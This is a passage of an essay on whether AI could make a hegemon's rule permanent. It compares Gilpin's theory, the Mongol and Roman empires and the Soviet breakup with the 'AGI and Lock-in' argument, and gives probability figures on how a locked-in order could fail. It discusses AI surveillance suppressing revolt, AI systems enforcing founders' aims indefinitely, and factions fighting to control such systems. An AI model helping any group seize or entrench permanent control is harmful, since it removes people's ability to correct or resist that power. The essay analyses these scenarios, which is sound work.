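The political scientist Robert Gilpin gave a more general account in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A state expands until further expansion costs more than it brings in. After that, the cost of defending its position tends to grow faster than its income, partly because rivals acquire its technology and partly because its citizens want to spend more on themselves. The problem gets worse when a rival's economy overtakes the state's own, which is how Britain lost its lead.

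Suppose a hegemon spends 10 percent of its income on control, and its income grows by 2 percent a year while the cost of control grows by 3 percent. The share spent on control doubles to 20 percent in 71 years. If AI cuts the cost to 1 percent of income and the growth rates stay the same, the share takes about 236 years to return to 10 percent. If rivals with their own AI make the cost grow by 7 percent a year, the share returns to 10 percent in about 48 years. AI would therefore ease Gilpin's problem, that the cost of control outgrows income, for a long time if the leader kept the technology to itself, but for much less time if it spread.

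Disputes over succession did the most damage to the Mongol Empire. Genghis Khan's descendants had no fixed rule for choosing the next ruler, so each ruler's death set off a contest. After the Great Khan Möngke died in 1259, his brothers Kublai and Ariq Böke fought a four-year civil war. Kublai won, but the western Mongol states no longer took orders from him, and two of them had already gone to war with each other. The empire split even though no outside power had become strong enough to defeat it as a whole.

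AI could make succession struggles rarer but more vicious. An AI that carried out a dead ruler's instructions might remove the need for an heir, but somebody would have the power to change those instructions, and rivals would want that power badly. A Mongol prince who lost the capital could still raise his own army, whereas the losers in a struggle for control of an AI system might be left with nothing.

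Internal division and revolt have defeated states with great military strength. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but they were no use against republics that wanted to leave or disagreement among leaders in Moscow about whether to stop them. AI surveillance would reduce the chance of a popular revolt, since organisers need to communicate and meet. It would be less effective against divisions among the rulers, who would know how the system worked and might control parts of it.

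### What kept Rome together

Rome lasted much longer than the Mongol Empire, though its weapons were not much better than its enemies'. Roman soldiers copied their short sword from Spain and their mail armour from the Celts. In 216 BC Hannibal killed perhaps 50,000 Roman and allied soldiers in one day at Cannae and expected Rome's Italian allies to abandon it. Much of the south did, but most of central Italy stayed loyal and supplied new armies.

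The allies wanted citizenship in return, and in 91 BC many of them rebelled because Rome would not grant it. Rome ended the war largely by making most Italians citizens. In AD 48 the emperor Claudius persuaded the Senate to admit nobles from Gaul. According to the historian Tacitus, he argued that Athens and Sparta had failed because they treated conquered people as foreigners. Within 50 years Rome had an emperor from Spain, and in 212 Caracalla made nearly all free inhabitants of the empire citizens.

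Local elites also made the empire cheap to run. In the second century, only about 150 senior officials governed provinces with some 50 million people. City councils collected the taxes and kept order in exchange for status, access to Roman law and a chance at a career in Rome for their members. Such an empire could survive terrible leadership. More than twenty emperors ruled between 235 and 284, and most of them died violently. Large regions broke away during this period and then returned. The western government fell in 476, but the eastern half survived until 1453.

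Rome could also be merciless, as it was when it destroyed Carthage, and its long survival makes it an exception. But it shared citizenship and office because it needed other people. An AI hegemon that could administer provinces without local councils would have less reason to share either, and the people it excluded would have no stake in keeping it in power. If its AI failed, even briefly, few people would want to help restore its rule. A coalition that shared its benefits might be closer to Rome.

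### The case for lock-in

Some writers think that AI could make an order permanent, which they call lock-in. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, admits in *Weak point in “most important century”* that the part about societies lasting billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy". That part relied on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later worked out a fuller argument with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022).

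Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Founders could preserve their aims exactly. Later generations reinterpret a written constitution, but an AI that understood the founders' intentions could be stored and consulted about new cases for as long as its data survived.
2. AI systems could carry out those aims indefinitely. They don't age, and if one began to change its aims, others could detect this and restore an earlier copy.
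3. The institution could defend itself. If it began with most of the world's economic and military power, no outside rival could overthrow it. AI police could prevent a revolt, and copies in many places would survive natural disasters.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could probably last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this would be technically feasible, not that anyone will do it. The same methods could protect a democratic constitution or a dictator's wishes.

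Digital storage is the strongest part of the argument, because it can preserve instructions more reliably than any priesthood or civil service has. Suppose there are three copies of an instruction, each has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and a yearly check resets every copy to the majority version. The majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 years. With nine copies, it will be wrong about once in 82 million years.

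### How a locked-in order could still fail

That calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If all nine run the same software and there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that a shared flaw corrupts them together, the order is more likely than not to fail within 700 years, however many copies it keeps. The founders could also make an error at the start, and if the AI slightly misunderstood them, it would preserve that misunderstanding exactly.

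The difference between a long hegemony and a permanent one is very large in such calculations.

| Chance of collapse each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 37% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 0.1 percent | 90% | 37% | Practically none |
| 0.01 percent | 99% | 90% | Practically none |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

A dictatorship with a 0.1 percent chance of collapse each year would seem permanent to everyone living under it. But nobody could test an institution well enough to show that its annual risk was one in a million. Those who think permanence is possible can answer that the risk might fall over time as the institution found and repaired its weaknesses.

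Factional conflict would be most dangerous at the beginning, because the founders would first have to agree on what to make permanent, and each would know that a defeat could never be reversed. This would also be the last chance for aides, engineers and generals to resist. The founders might compromise by giving several factions a veto, but factions with separate AI systems could still fight each other later.

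New technology could also surprise the rulers. A dissident might find a way to deceive the surveillance system or make a weapon from ordinary materials. The rulers could ban private research, but their own AI would need to keep studying possible threats, and its discoveries might give one group of officials an advantage over the rest. The danger would fade if science ran out of important things to discover, but nobody knows whether or when that will happen.

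Rulers' aims might also change. Parliament supported the slave trade in the eighteenth century, when Britain was one of the world's leading slave traders, but banned it in 1807. If ministers in 1750 had been able to lock in their aims, they would probably have preserved the slave trade. Britain gave up India in 1947 partly because it could no longer afford to hold it by force and partly because many British voters no longer wanted to.

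Founders who worried about such mistakes could let later generations amend the rules. They would then have to decide who could amend them, and any group that gained that authority could end the order.
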